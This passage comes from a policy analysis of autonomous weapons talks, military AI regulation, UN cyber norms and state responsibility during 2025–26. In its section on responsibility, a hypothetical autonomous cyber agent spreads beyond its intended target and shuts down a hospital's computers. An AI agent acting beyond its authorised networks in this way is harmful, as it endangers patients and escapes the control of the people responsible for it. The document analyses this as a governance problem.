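Human control was harder to settle. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) reports that in March several states wanted binding language requiring it throughout a weapon's life. By the last session, the draft paragraph said that only a human may change a weapon's target and mission parameters, and that someone must be able to deactivate it, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). France's delegate later said that the report's omissions included legal reviews of modified weapons and limits on a system changing its own mission. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* says that the United States sought flexibility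 on human judgement.

The remaining text leaves governments plenty of room to interpret it. Italy's delegate said that humans may exercise judgement and control "directly or indirectly". Türkiye stated for the record that the words set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control.

The chair removed the paragraph on manufacture because of a drafting problem, which he explains in United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript from 3 September. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it is treaty language, but "should" would have made existing obligations sound optional. He said that the paragraph might return in future negotiations. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the removal, and Armenia had wanted the text to address transfers and the risk of weapons being diverted to other users.

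The December 2025 draft did not contain the words "predictability" or "reliability", although Brazil's delegate said that every version before the adopted report had included both. The July 2026 draft did include them, and the ICRC praised it for requiring weapons to be adequately predictable and reliable, but negotiators removed the words in September. The adopted report does call for people to be able to understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances, which is close to the December wording.

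Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. Yet Austria, Brazil and Human Rights Watch considered the result good enough to start negotiating a treaty. They were probably right, since a treaty needs an agreed scope and negotiators can add prohibitions later. The result doesn't bind anyone yet, and Türkiye said the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument.

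### The Review Conference of November 2026

By then, support for a treaty had grown a great deal. In 2021, Human Rights Watch counted 40 countries that wanted new law, including China, which wanted to ban only use. That year's Review Conference ended with an agreement to hold ten more days of talks. In Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025), 42 states, including France, Germany and Pakistan, backed negotiations based on the draft text. A year later, Human Rights Watch counted 76.

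Support in the General Assembly is wider but weaker. In the autumn of 2025, 156 states in its First Committee voted for a resolution asking the CCW's parties to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiation" (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). In December, 164 states voted for it in the full Assembly. In October 2026, 163 states in the First Committee supported a call to negotiate an instrument, according to Anews. Voting for such a resolution commits a government to little, so the 76 are a better guide to which states would negotiate.

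The Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November until the early hours of 21 November. Beforehand, Human Rights Watch (2026), with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, set out campaigners' call for a one-year mandate to negotiate a new protocol. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations on a legally binding instrument. Khaama Press, an Afghan outlet relaying Reuters, reported that around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, but that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Their opposition blocked it because the conference decides by consensus.

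Some delegations would not accept even the word "negotiate". The conference's president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, said the parties settled on "develop" instead, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, and it could recommend a binding protocol.

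The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, but acknowledged that Guterres had wanted states to conclude one by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and urged states to find a way to deliver what the 163 had asked for. Nicole van Rooijen, who runs Stop Killer Robots, said that delay "puts civilians and humanity at risk", and her coalition described the mandate as "watered-down".

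Nakamitsu has a point, since the previous mandate was to formulate elements of an instrument without prejudging its nature, while the new one is to develop the instrument itself and address its status. But the outcome is closer to what the United States asked for than to what the campaigners wanted. In September the US delegate had called for a multi-year mandate with more time for legal and technical work, while Austria's had warned that another round of deliberation would resolve nothing.

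The opponents can use the same veto again in 2028. They could accept strong wording if it is not binding, or a binding text that only repeats existing law. Switzerland has said it is open to combining legally binding and politically binding elements. One possible compromise is therefore a short protocol with a few bans, alongside a longer voluntary document on testing, training and control.

### What this treaty would leave out

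Even the full treaty the ICRC wants would not cover decision-support software. Lavender reportedly marked people as suspected militants, but officers approved the strikes, so a ban on autonomous weapons that target people would not have applied. It would not have applied to Maven's role at Minab either. A government that wanted to keep its weapons outside the treaty could have software choose specific targets and an officer approve them in seconds. It would then argue about whether the officer had really chosen them.

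SIPRI (2025) warns that states may be missing a chance to align the talks on autonomous weapons with wider discussions of military AI. But the experts needed more than a decade to agree on a definition of just one kind of weapon, and adding software that only gives advice would probably have delayed them further.

The December draft also does not mention cyber operations, and the adopted definition refers to weapons that engage a target with force. An agent that opened a dam's floodgates might qualify, but one that copied files or shut down a hospital's computers would be much harder to include. The September decision to limit the text to humanitarian law excludes even more cyber operations, because most take place in peacetime, when that law does not apply.

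## The case for relying on existing law and national control

The United States, Russia, Israel and India have resisted new binding rules on military AI. All four accept that humanitarian law governs it, but each wants to decide how that law applies to its own weapons. Their reasons for resisting differ, so a concession that satisfied one could easily annoy another.

### What each government objects to

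The American objection is largely to the United Nations. When the General Assembly's First Committee voted on a resolution about military AI in November 2025, the US delegate warned of "centralized control over a critical technology" and argued that settling the future of AI at the UN would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation (UN Transcripts, *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting*, 2025). The delegate still welcomed talks with other countries outside the UN. President Trump was blunter in September 2026, telling world leaders that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Borenstein, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, 2026).

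The resolution provided only for three days of informal talks in Geneva and a factual summary, at an estimated cost of $77,600. Russia complained that several paragraphs dwelt on risks, but when the committee voted separately on one of them, no state opposed it. That vote fits the US explanation that the problem was the forum. At the CCW's Review Conference a year later, the United States proposed its own common guidelines. They would be non-binding and take five years to draft, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*.

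Russia, by contrast, wants to keep the subject in UN bodies that work by consensus, where it can block decisions. Its submission to the Secretary-General's 2025 report asks states to confine the discussion to the CCW's expert group and the UN Disarmament Commission. Russia also calls the REAIM summits divisive and rejects terms such as "meaningful human control", predictability and reliability, arguing that they generally have no legal bearing.

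Yet the same submission lists limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of use among the ways to control AI weapons. Supporters of a treaty want nearly the same limits. Russia disagrees with them about who may require these limits, since it would leave the form of human control to each state and does not think direct control is the only option. It would even accept supervision by "an upper-level control system" in place of a human operator, which most treaty supporters would not regard as human control.

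Russia does not oppose all UN resolutions on AI. In November 2026 another Assembly committee voted 79 to 57 to approve a Russian text on AI from which Russia had expressly excluded military uses, the Russian outlet CNews reported. Russia's UN ambassador has said that Moscow sees no reason for further limits on military AI, according to 72news, a Russian regional site.

Israel supported the voluntary approach until recently. In its April 2025 submission, it said it had voted for the Assembly's first resolution on military AI and endorsed a US-led declaration on the subject. It called for "pragmatic, balanced and incremental" discussion, and argued that the term AI can still be interpreted in several ways and that the technology may help armies obey humanitarian law. Eight months later, it voted against the follow-up resolution.

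India is the closest of the four to accepting regulation. Its submission supports "collective global efforts to appropriately regulate" military AI, provided the rules cover applications and not the technology itself. India worries that rules could cut developing countries off from useful technology, probably partly because it spent decades under other countries' export controls on nuclear and missile equipment. It voted for the 2025 resolution and abstained only on two paragraphs about human rights law. In October 2026 its delegate told the First Committee that humans should take any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

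### The General Assembly's record

The opponents are isolated in the Assembly's votes, though their number has grown. The figures below are for the full Assembly, but the 2024 opponents are taken from the committee vote in the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The 2025 opponents are from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025).

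| Resolution | What it did | For | Against | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 79/239, December 2024 | Asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views on military AI | 159 | 2 | North Korea, Russia |
| 80/58, December 2025 | Called three days of informal talks on military AI | 167 | 5 | Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| AI in nuclear command, December 2025 | Demanded human control over nuclear command systems | 118 | 9 | The same five, with Argentina, the Central African Republic, France and the United Kingdom |

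The United States and Israel switched their votes from yes to no within a year. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) connects the American change with Trump's aim of "global dominance" in AI. France, Britain and the United States had promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so their votes against the nuclear resolution do not mean that they want machines to make those decisions.

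The informal talks took place from 15 to 17 June 2026, and the United States did not attend. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that states discussed options ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to a voluntary pledge to keep it out of decisions to kill. Russia rejected anything binding. Participants largely agreed that more talks would be useful, but they could not question the United States, which had just used AI-assisted targeting in a major war.

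PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire* reports that in the First Committee's debate that autumn, the United States maintained that the UN was the wrong place to discuss military "superintelligence", Trump's new word for AI. But its boycott is not complete. UNIDIR opened a centre on AI and security in the summer of 2026 with money from all five major nuclear powers, including the United States, its director said in ETV Bharat's *New UN Initiative Will Aim To Tackle The Military Uses Of AI* (2026). The 163 votes reported in Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* were for a separate resolution on autonomous weapons, so they do not measure support for talks on military AI as a whole.

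### Does AI make attacks more precise?

If AI spares civilians, rules that delay it will cost lives. The United States made the most detailed version of this argument in a 2018 working paper for the CCW's experts, which described five benefits:

- munitions that destroy or deactivate themselves, so that they do not kill a farmer years later
- sensors and software that alert commanders to civilians near a target
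- better estimates of the damage an attack would do
- automated identification and tracking, which can put a weapon on its target more accurately
- less need to shoot at once in self-defence

The last argument is probably the most persuasive. A frightened soldier at a checkpoint may fire at a car that fails to stop, but an army can have an unmanned vehicle wait, and accept losing it if the car turns out to be hostile.

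Russia's version is less reassuring. Russia argues in its submission, published by UNODA, that AI weapons can reduce harm from operators' mistakes, their mental or physical state, or "their moral, religious or ethical beliefs". Beliefs can make a soldier cruel, but they also lead some soldiers to refuse to fire on civilians. A weapon without beliefs would carry out an unlawful order as readily as a lawful one.

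The evidence is strongest for defence against missiles and rockets. Israel's Iron Dome calculates where an incoming rocket will land and normally fires an interceptor only if the rocket threatens people or something valuable. This task is easier than a targeting system's, because the software must recognise a rocket on a ballistic path and seldom has to distinguish a civilian from a fighter.

For attacks on the ground, "precision" can mean that a weapon hit the point its operators aimed at or that they aimed at the right thing, and governments tend to conflate the two. The missiles at Minab seem to have been precise in the first sense. So were many of the weapons used in the US-led campaign to take the Syrian city of Raqqa from Islamic State in 2017. The campaign's commander challenged critics to find a more precise air campaign in history. Amnesty International and Airwars later concluded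 that the coalition had killed more than 1,600 civilians there, ten times the 159 it had admitted to by then. Raqqa was not an AI-run campaign, but it shows why low civilian harm should not be inferred from accurate weapons.

AI might help with the second kind of precision, but the public evidence that it does is weak. Human analysts did better than Maven in the Pentagon's 2024 figures, though these are now old. Lavender's reported error rate is 10 per cent, but nobody has published a comparable rate for officers working without it.

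Even if AI makes strikes more accurate, it could leave civilians worse off, because it also increases the number of strikes. Suppose an army strikes 100 targets a day and ten of them are wrong. AI then halves the error rate to 5 per cent and raises the pace to 340 targets a day, the American average in Iran. The army now makes 17 wrong strikes a day. In this example, AI spares civilians only if the pace less than doubles or if faster strikes end the war sooner. The Iran war gives little reason to expect a shorter war, since fighting continued long after the main air campaign.

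The governments that argue AI makes strikes more precise are the ones that could test the claim, because they hold the records of what their software proposed, what officers approved and what the missiles hit. Comparing civilian deaths per strike and per month, with and without AI, would be difficult but possible, and armies could publish the results in general terms without revealing how a system works. Until one does, the claim remains unproven, though it is a reasonable hope for some uses.

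The argument that accurate autonomous weapons save lives is a good reason to oppose a total ban, which few governments now propose, but it does not justify opposing tests. If accuracy saves lives, a state should want a rule requiring it, and such a rule would favour whoever builds the best weapons. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the reported American and Russian effort in September to remove the word "reliably" from the experts' text.

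### Whether existing law is enough

Humanitarian law was general enough to cover aircraft, guided missiles and computer code, and treaty supporters admit that a new treaty would add little if it only repeated that law. The argument is weaker when governments have to say what existing law requires of an autonomous weapon. They disagree about whether it requires human control and when an attack begins, and the states most satisfied with the law have also resisted text that would settle these questions. Two governments can therefore apply the same rule to the same munition, reach opposite conclusions and both claim to comply.

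They also disagree about which law applies. The United States and India told the First Committee that they reject human rights law as a basis for rules on military AI, and Russia took a similar position. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that the right to life continues in wartime, but that humanitarian law determines which killings are arbitrary, so the dispute may change little on the battlefield. It matters more in occupied territory, in detention, and in the surveillance used to compile target lists, where humanitarian law covers privacy less fully. UN Transcripts also records Iran saying it is premature to assume that humanitarian law itself applies fully to AI, so "existing law" is less settled than its defenders suggest.

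### Definitions, cheating and sovereignty

History gives some support to Israel's point about changing definitions. In 1868 a group of states banned explosive projectiles lighter than 400 grams, to protect soldiers from exploding bullets. By the First World War, air forces were firing small explosive rounds at aircraft and airships, and the weight limit no longer matched military practice. But the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers bans laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently, without mentioning wavelength or power, and its wording still works. Definitions based on what a weapon does seem to last longer than those based on how it is built. The CCW experts' definition of autonomous weapons is based on what the weapons can do. Mexico's delegate, who voted for the 2025 resolution, made a stronger objection to the phrase "responsible use", which states had never agreed how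 to define.

A more serious worry is that law-abiding states would keep a treaty while their enemies broke it or never joined. A similar worry arose over landmines. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines over the winter of 2025–26, because Russia had never joined and they feared an invasion. Poland also abstained on the UN General Assembly's 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons, according to the United Nations. Governments in that position are unlikely to give up a weapon they think might stop a Russian invasion.

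This objection applies to some rules much more than to others. A ban on a useful weapon puts an army at a large disadvantage if its enemy keeps the weapon. A duty to test weapons or check the age of target records takes time to meet, but it also leaves the army with weapons that work and fewer wasted missiles. Defenders of existing law already accept a one-sided burden, because the ban on attacking civilians binds an army even when its enemy ignores it.

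Article 11 of the UN Charter allows the General Assembly to consider principles for disarmament and the regulation of armaments and to make recommendations, none of which can bind American forces. The strong form of the sovereignty argument, that an international body has no business discussing weapons, is therefore wrong. The weaker form, India's request that rules respect national jurisdiction and capacities, is more convincing. To judge a targeting system, an international inspector would need its data, its software and probably its target list, and no government at war would hand those over. This is a reason to leave the testing to states, but they can still agree on what the tests should cover.

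### What national control consists of

The United States has the most developed national rules, and its delegate boasted to the First Committee that it was the first country to issue a policy on autonomous weapons. That policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. Many people believe that it bans autonomous weapons or requires a person to approve every strike. It does neither. It sets up a procedure:

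1. Before formal development, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff review the proposal. Among other things, they check that the design leaves commanders enough judgement over the use of force.
2. Testers try the weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts.
3. Before fielding, a similar panel of senior officials reviews the weapon again.
4. Lawyers review it at both stages.

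Some weapons are exempt from review by the senior panels, including supervised systems that defend ships and bases against incoming missiles. The deputy secretary can also waive the panels, but not the legal review, when there is an urgent military need. These exceptions are sensible for an army that may have to adapt in weeks, but they weaken oversight when a government is most tempted to hurry.

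The directive's scope is a larger limitation. It excludes cyber capabilities and covers only weapon systems, so software such as Maven that proposes targets to an officer does not need the senior reviews. The best-known national policy therefore omits the same two uses of AI that a treaty on autonomous weapons would miss.

OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, signed in early 2026, cites the 2023 version of the directive. The Pentagon could later issue a stricter or looser version without consent from Congress or allies. The Senate bill from Coons and Reed would put limits into a statute, which officials could not revise on their own.

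The other three governments have published less. In their submissions to UNODA, Russia mentions a 2022 concept paper on AI weapons and says that its law takes full account of the principles CCW members agreed in 2019. India is developing a framework with five principles: reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. The list does not include human control, although India calls human judgement essential elsewhere in its submission. Israel lists measures states should take, including legal reviews and oversight by senior officials, but does not describe how its own forces carry these out.

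In 2023 the United States tried to turn its national practice into a common standard with the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. States that endorse the non-binding declaration promise, among other things, to conduct legal reviews, test their systems, train the people who use them, and build in a way to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. An early version would have committed nuclear-armed states to human control over nuclear weapons, but the final version of November 2023 left this out. Nearly 60 states, including Israel, had endorsed the declaration by early 2025, but Russia, China and India had not.

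The declaration's present standing is doubtful. In April 2025, Israel wrote that it looked forward to further meetings under it. That November, the US delegate to the First Committee listed American achievements on military AI, including the Pentagon's directive and its ethical principles, but left out the declaration, which the United States had drafted. The other governments' endorsements still stand as promises, but a voluntary standard depends heavily on its sponsor, and this one was meant to be the American alternative to a treaty.

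Article 36 of Protocol I requires states to conduct legal reviews of weapons. The Protocol has more than 170 parties, but researchers have usually found only about 20 states with standing review procedures, a few of them outside the Protocol. The true number may be higher, because states need not announce that they conduct reviews. Many of the other states build no weapons and may assume that the seller has reviewed the ones they buy. But Article 36 also applies to purchased weapons, and the seller's lawyers will not have considered where the buyer plans to use them.

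## Rules for state cyber operations: voluntary norms or a treaty

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons excludes cyber capabilities, and the draft treaty text on such weapons does not mention cyber operations. States discuss cyber operations in separate UN talks, which began in 1998 and have produced voluntary norms. Russia wants a cyber treaty, although it rejects binding rules on military AI, while most Western governments prefer to apply the norms and existing law.

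### The 11 norms of 2015

In 2015 experts from 20 governments, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on 11 norms, and the General Assembly called on all states to be guided by them. Under three of the norms, states should avoid:

- knowingly letting others use their territory for internationally wrongful cyber acts
- damaging or impairing critical infrastructure that serves the public
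- harming another country's computer emergency response teams, the specialists who deal with intrusions, or using their own teams to attack

Under the other eight norms, states should cooperate on security, weigh the evidence before blaming anyone for an incident, help each other against criminals and terrorists, respect human rights online, protect their own critical infrastructure, answer requests for help from countries under attack, keep supply chains secure, and report software vulnerabilities.

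The infrastructure norm is weaker than it looks because it covers only activity that is contrary to a state's "obligations under international law" and that "intentionally damages" infrastructure or otherwise impairs its service. A government that considers its operation lawful can therefore say that the norm doesn't apply. Each state also decides for itself which infrastructure is critical, although a later expert report gave examples in 2021, such as power, water, finance and elections.

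The norms supplement existing law. In 2013 UN experts agreed that international law, and the UN Charter in particular, applies to what states do online. A cyber operation with effects like those of a bombing could therefore break the Charter's ban on the use of force. Smaller operations are harder to judge. EU Cyber Direct's *A New Era in Cyber Diplomacy* counts more than 100 states that have published views on how the law applies, alone or through a regional body, and these views conflict. France holds that an intrusion can violate sovereignty by itself, while Britain does not accept that sovereignty is a separate rule that an intrusion could break.

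### What the July 2025 report added on AI

The UN working group's final report, adopted by consensus in July 2025, recognises AI as a security risk but contains no concrete measures, according to Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism*. Many developing countries wanted more attention to dangers such as AI-generated malware. The United States and Israel thought dwelling on risks would overshadow the benefits, and the EU did not want to duplicate AI talks elsewhere. Negotiators shortened the paragraph on AI and quantum computing, though it still refers to large language models.

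They also removed a list of critical infrastructure. Russia had opposed naming sectors such as health care, energy and finance, because a list might imply that one approach suits every country. The United States wanted the report to mention malware that governments plant in infrastructure ahead of a conflict, but could not get consensus for it.

Observers disagree about how the report treats international law. Digital Watch reads it as confirming that international law applies online. Global Partners Digital, a human rights organisation, complains in *The OEWG ends and a new UN cybersecurity permanent mechanism is born* (2025) that the chair removed previously agreed wording on this point. The chair also removed a reference to a 2024 Red Cross resolution on protecting civilians from cyber operations in armed conflict. Earlier consensus reports still stand, so states can make the same legal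 arguments as before, but the omissions help those who say that existing law is not enough.

### The Global Mechanism since March 2026

The Global Mechanism, the permanent forum that replaced the working group, has spent much of its first year on procedure. At its first meeting, in March 2026, states elected the Salvadoran ambassador Egriselda López as chair. They could not agree on an agenda or on who should lead the two thematic groups, according to Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security discusses procedures, debates co-facilitator appointments*. CADE's *UN ICT security forum discusses procedures amid disagreement over facilitator roles* reports that Russia, Iran, China and Belarus wanted all states to choose the groups' leaders by consensus.

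López appointed the leaders of the two groups herself before the first full session, which met in New York from 20 to 24 July. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* lists Australia and Egypt as leaders of the group on new threats and technologies that affect critical infrastructure. Malaysia and the Netherlands lead the other group, which covers the skills and institutions that countries need to protect themselves.

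AI came up repeatedly in July. Countries including France, Japan and Brazil described it as a force multiplier that finds vulnerabilities automatically, speeds up attacks and lets groups with fewer resources carry them out. Delegations also asked the Mechanism to avoid repeating other UN discussions of AI. That is a reasonable request from missions with few staff, but no other forum is clearly responsible for AI agents that carry out intrusions.

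The thematic groups are due to meet for the first time from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to ThreatCluster's *Launch of Global Mechanism on ICTs for International Security* (2026). In the automatic transcript of the UN's *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), Germany and South Korea suggested that the groups start with infrastructure and ransomware, while Kiribati advised states to "consolidate before we expand" and put the 11 norms into practice first. China's delegate objected to letting the chair choose topics based on how much support they had, saying this would turn consensus into a kind of vote.

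### Russia's case for a treaty

Russia argues that voluntary norms leave nobody accountable. According to Global Partners Digital, Russia and Iran told the working group in March 2023 that accountability for peacetime attacks on infrastructure depends on a binding agreement. That year, Russia, Belarus, North Korea, Nicaragua and Syria circulated a concept for a UN convention on international information security. *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), by NAIIS, a Russian association that takes part in the talks, calls progress towards binding obligations the Mechanism's most important function. NAIIS expects such obligations to help protect supply chains and stop malicious software from spreading.

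The history of the norms partly supports this argument. The attackers behind NotPetya and the 2022 satellite hack ignored the infrastructure norm, and Western governments blamed Russia for both. But Russia denies such accusations, and it could deny them just as easily under a treaty. When the EU and Britain imposed sanctions on nine people and four organisations from Russia over alleged cyber attacks in mid-July 2026, a Russian diplomat called the charges fabricated.

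Russia uses "information security" to cover more than computers. A Russian draft convention from 2011 listed psychological campaigns to destabilise another country's society as a threat. *Всемирный механизм в действии* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, says that in July 2026 Russia's delegate called the use of technology to undermine sovereignty and interfere in internal affairs the greatest danger, and complained that satellite internet services had been used to incite protest. Under a treaty built on these ideas, a government could treat foreign journalism or an uncensored internet connection as a form of attack. Western governments therefore have good reason to fear that a treaty would legitimise state control of information.

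Russia's complaint about technology companies is more convincing. Its delegate said these companies present themselves as neutral while working for armed forces and intelligence agencies. The Pentagon's agreements with AI developers fit that description, though Russia's own technology companies have little independence from the state.

### The Western case for existing law

Opponents of a treaty also worry about the negotiations. Global Partners Digital expects them to be long and bitter and to distract from applying existing law. A state accused of an attack could claim that the rules were still under discussion. The organisation also cites the UN cybercrime convention as a warning that a treaty might harm human rights. Russia led the effort to start that convention. The General Assembly approved negotiations in 2019 by 79 votes to 60, over Western objections, and states adopted the text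 five years later. Negotiations on a cyber treaty could also begin by majority vote despite Western objections.

Western governments have weakened their own position, though, by opposing a forum for discussing what the law requires. A draft of the 2025 report provided for a thematic group on international law. Some European states and the United States feared that the group would be used to promote treaty proposals. Several African states replied that discussing the law did not commit anyone to a particular outcome, but negotiators dropped the group. States can still publish their separate views, but without the group they have no obvious forum in which to reconcile them.

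Western governments also disagree with each other on some points. The United States told the July session that threats come from particular countries and promised to name those countries and hold them to account. It named Iran first.

### China's separate view

China often votes with Russia on cyber questions but did not sponsor the 2023 concept. In the 2025 talks it asked for a balance between voluntary norms and international law. It also wanted to keep a reference to using information technology for "exclusively peaceful purposes". The United States, Italy and Brazil, among others, answered that states already use cyber operations in conflict, so the report should emphasise the legal limits. Negotiators kept the reference to peaceful purposes but deleted "exclusively".

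China has since added AI to its complaint. Its delegate told the July session that one state was building AI into its strategy for offensive cyber operations, using technology companies in those operations, and speaking openly of destroying other countries' critical infrastructure. The delegate evidently meant the United States. Because the most capable AI models can both defend and attack networks, China also objected to Western states discussing them in a small circle and wanted all interested countries to take part.

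Anthropic's report that a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude makes the complaint look selective. But China has asked for multilateral talks on what these models can do in cyber operations, which goes further than the one shortened paragraph in the 2025 report.

### The dispute over Russia's draft in October 2026

In October, Russia submitted a draft resolution to the General Assembly's First Committee in favour of a binding treaty centred on national sovereignty. France said Russia's actions were incompatible with the principles it preached there, and Ukraine accused Russia of trying to control the Mechanism from outside because it could not do so from inside. PressAfrik reports that Australia supported the critics and Iran took a milder position. Russia said the wording was neutral and faithful to earlier UN work.

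Press reports on the debate do not mention a vote, so the outcome is unclear. The Russian resolution that another committee approved in November was a separate text on non-military AI.

Earlier votes suggest a Russian draft can pass, but with less support than Western ones. In 2020 the committee approved an American cyber resolution by 153 votes to 11 and a Russian one by 104 to 50, according to the UN's *First Committee Approves 15 Draft Resolutions, Decisions on Disarmament Measures*. In 2023 it approved a Western-backed plan for a permanent cyber forum by 158 to 10, with Russia and China voting against, UN records show. Even a clear win would not give Russia a treaty that binds Western states. Negotiations within the Mechanism would need consensus, and a treaty that a majority negotiated elsewhere would bind only the states that joined it.

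### Who is responsible when an agent spreads

Suppose a military unit sends an autonomous agent into the network of a rival's defence ministry. The agent finds a contractor's password and uses it to enter the contractor's network. From there, without anyone in the unit choosing the target, it shuts down the computers of another of the contractor's clients, a hospital in a third country.

The state that released the agent cannot avoid responsibility by blaming the software. Under the law of state responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission restated in 2001, a state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even when they exceed their orders, and releasing the agent was an act of its armed forces.

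It is harder to say which rule the state broke. The infrastructure norm refers to intentional damage, and the ban on intervention requires coercion, which an accident does not involve. France could call the shutdown a violation of sovereignty, but on the British view there might be no breach unless the effects amounted to a use of force. The hospital's government could therefore prove who was responsible, which is itself difficult, and still have no agreed legal claim. Greater autonomy makes this problem worse because operators foresee fewer of the agent's steps.

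The problem grows if the state gives the agent to a private group. A state is responsible for hackers who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. In 1986, the International Court of Justice set a demanding test for control, requiring that the state have effective control of the particular operation. A government that supplied an agent and a general aim could say it had not directed any particular operation. States could close much of this gap by agreeing that a government that releases or supplies an agent without enforceable limits is responsible for the damage the agent causes, even if the government did not intend it.

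### What due diligence requires

Due diligence is a state's duty to take reasonable steps when others use its territory to harm another country. In the leading case, from 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn British warships about mines in its waters. The norm on the use of territory applies a similar idea to cyber operations. According to the 2021 UN expert report, a state that knows of a wrongful act should take feasible steps to stop it, but need not monitor everything on its networks. France considers this a legal duty, while the United States and Israel do not accept that the law is settled.

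AI makes it less clear whose territory is involved. The group in Anthropic's report was apparently Chinese, its victims were in several countries, and the model belonged to an American company. The company detected the misuse, and the US government could hardly have stopped an operation it didn't know about. For commercial models, due diligence might therefore mean requiring developers to look for such misuse, close the accounts and warn the victims' governments. When anyone can download and run a model, no developer monitors its use, so the duty falls on the countries whose computers host the agent, and there may be dozens of them.

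Governments also have less time to respond. If an agent enters a new network every 20 minutes, it will have entered 72 more by the time a government that takes a day to respond to a warning does so. The UN's directory of contact points lists officials whom other governments can reach during an incident, but it would help only if someone answers at night and can have a server disconnected. Russia wants to improve the directory, according to NAIIS, so this may be one of the easier things to agree on. Poorer countries would still need help. According to a UN transcript, Kiribati told the July session that it had established its national response team under a 2023 law, and nobody could reasonably expect it to react as quickly as the United States.

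### Reviewing software that changes after approval

Legal reviewers can examine a missile before anyone fires it, but an autonomous cyber agent may write new code for each network it enters, so the code that does the damage does not exist during the review. After the review, the agent's developer may also update the underlying model, and its operators may give it new tools.

Lawyers can still review cyber capabilities, and the US Air Force has required them to do so since 2011. For an AI agent, lawyers would have to approve limits instead of finished code, such as the networks it is permitted to use and its expiry date. Engineers would need to enforce these limits with separate software that the agent cannot alter. Any change to the limits would require a new legal review.

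An update to the model is harder to handle because it can change how the agent behaves within the same limits. A new version might delete files that the old one only copied. Testers could run both versions through the same exercises and send the agent back for legal review if the results differed by more than an agreed margin. An army could avoid repeated reviews by keeping an old version, but that version would gradually become less effective as defences improved.

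Article 36 does not clearly require these reviews for agents that steal data in peacetime, so governments would have to adopt the reviews as policy.

### Adding risk-based rules for hospitals, power and nuclear command

The 2015 norms already contain a rough judgement of risk, because they single out targets where the harm would be severe. States could add to them by setting limits on what an agent may do without a person's approval. These are possible rules, not ones that states have agreed:

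| Target | Protection now | Rule for autonomous agents | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear command | General international law; none of the 11 norms names it | No entry, even to spy | States keep these networks secret |
| Hospitals | Special protection in armed conflict; infrastructure norm | No disruption, and withdrawal after accidental entry | Hospitals depend on outside suppliers and power |
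| Power grids | Infrastructure norm; in war, a grid can be a lawful target if it serves the enemy's forces | A person approves each disruptive step | Armed forces may want to attack them |
| A state's own networks | National law | Permitted, with records | A defensive agent might follow an intruder abroad |

The rules depend on the target and the action, so nobody would have to estimate the likelihood of harm before applying them. This avoids the arguments over how to count events in a risk matrix.

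The rule against entering nuclear command networks seems the most valuable, since a network's owner cannot easily tell whether an agent is copying data or preparing to disable a launch system. But an agent cannot avoid these networks if its operators don't know where they are. The practical solution is to restrict the agent to a list of permitted networks. Intelligence services would probably resist, because much of an agent's value lies in using stolen passwords to reach networks its operators had not thought of.

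Hospitals are easier to identify. The ICRC has been developing a digital emblem, the online equivalent of a red cross on a roof, which an AI agent could check before acting. Attackers might copy the emblem to protect their own servers, and criminals might use it to find hospitals. The emblem also would not help a hospital that loses its electricity, so a rule that covered hospitals but not their power supply would only partly protect patients.

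The Mechanism's first thematic group, which covers technology and critical infrastructure, could take this up. Rupp (2026), in *The UN's New Global Mechanism on Cybersecurity*, proposes that it spend its first two years on protecting critical infrastructure. Guidance on applying the existing infrastructure norm would be more likely to win agreement than a twelfth norm. Western governments say they want to put the norms into practice, and Russia could accept guidance without giving up its proposed treaty. In the 2025 talks, many states also supported a voluntary checklist of practical actions, which is still under discussion and could include limits on agents. Russia would have to drop its objection to naming sectors, at least for hospitals.

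### Why states keep cyber and weapons talks apart

Part of the reason is legal, since the experts on autonomous weapons limit themselves to humanitarian law, which does not apply to most cyber operations. Another reason is that intelligence agencies conduct many of these operations. International law does not generally prohibit spying, and few governments want weapons negotiators to examine what their spies do.

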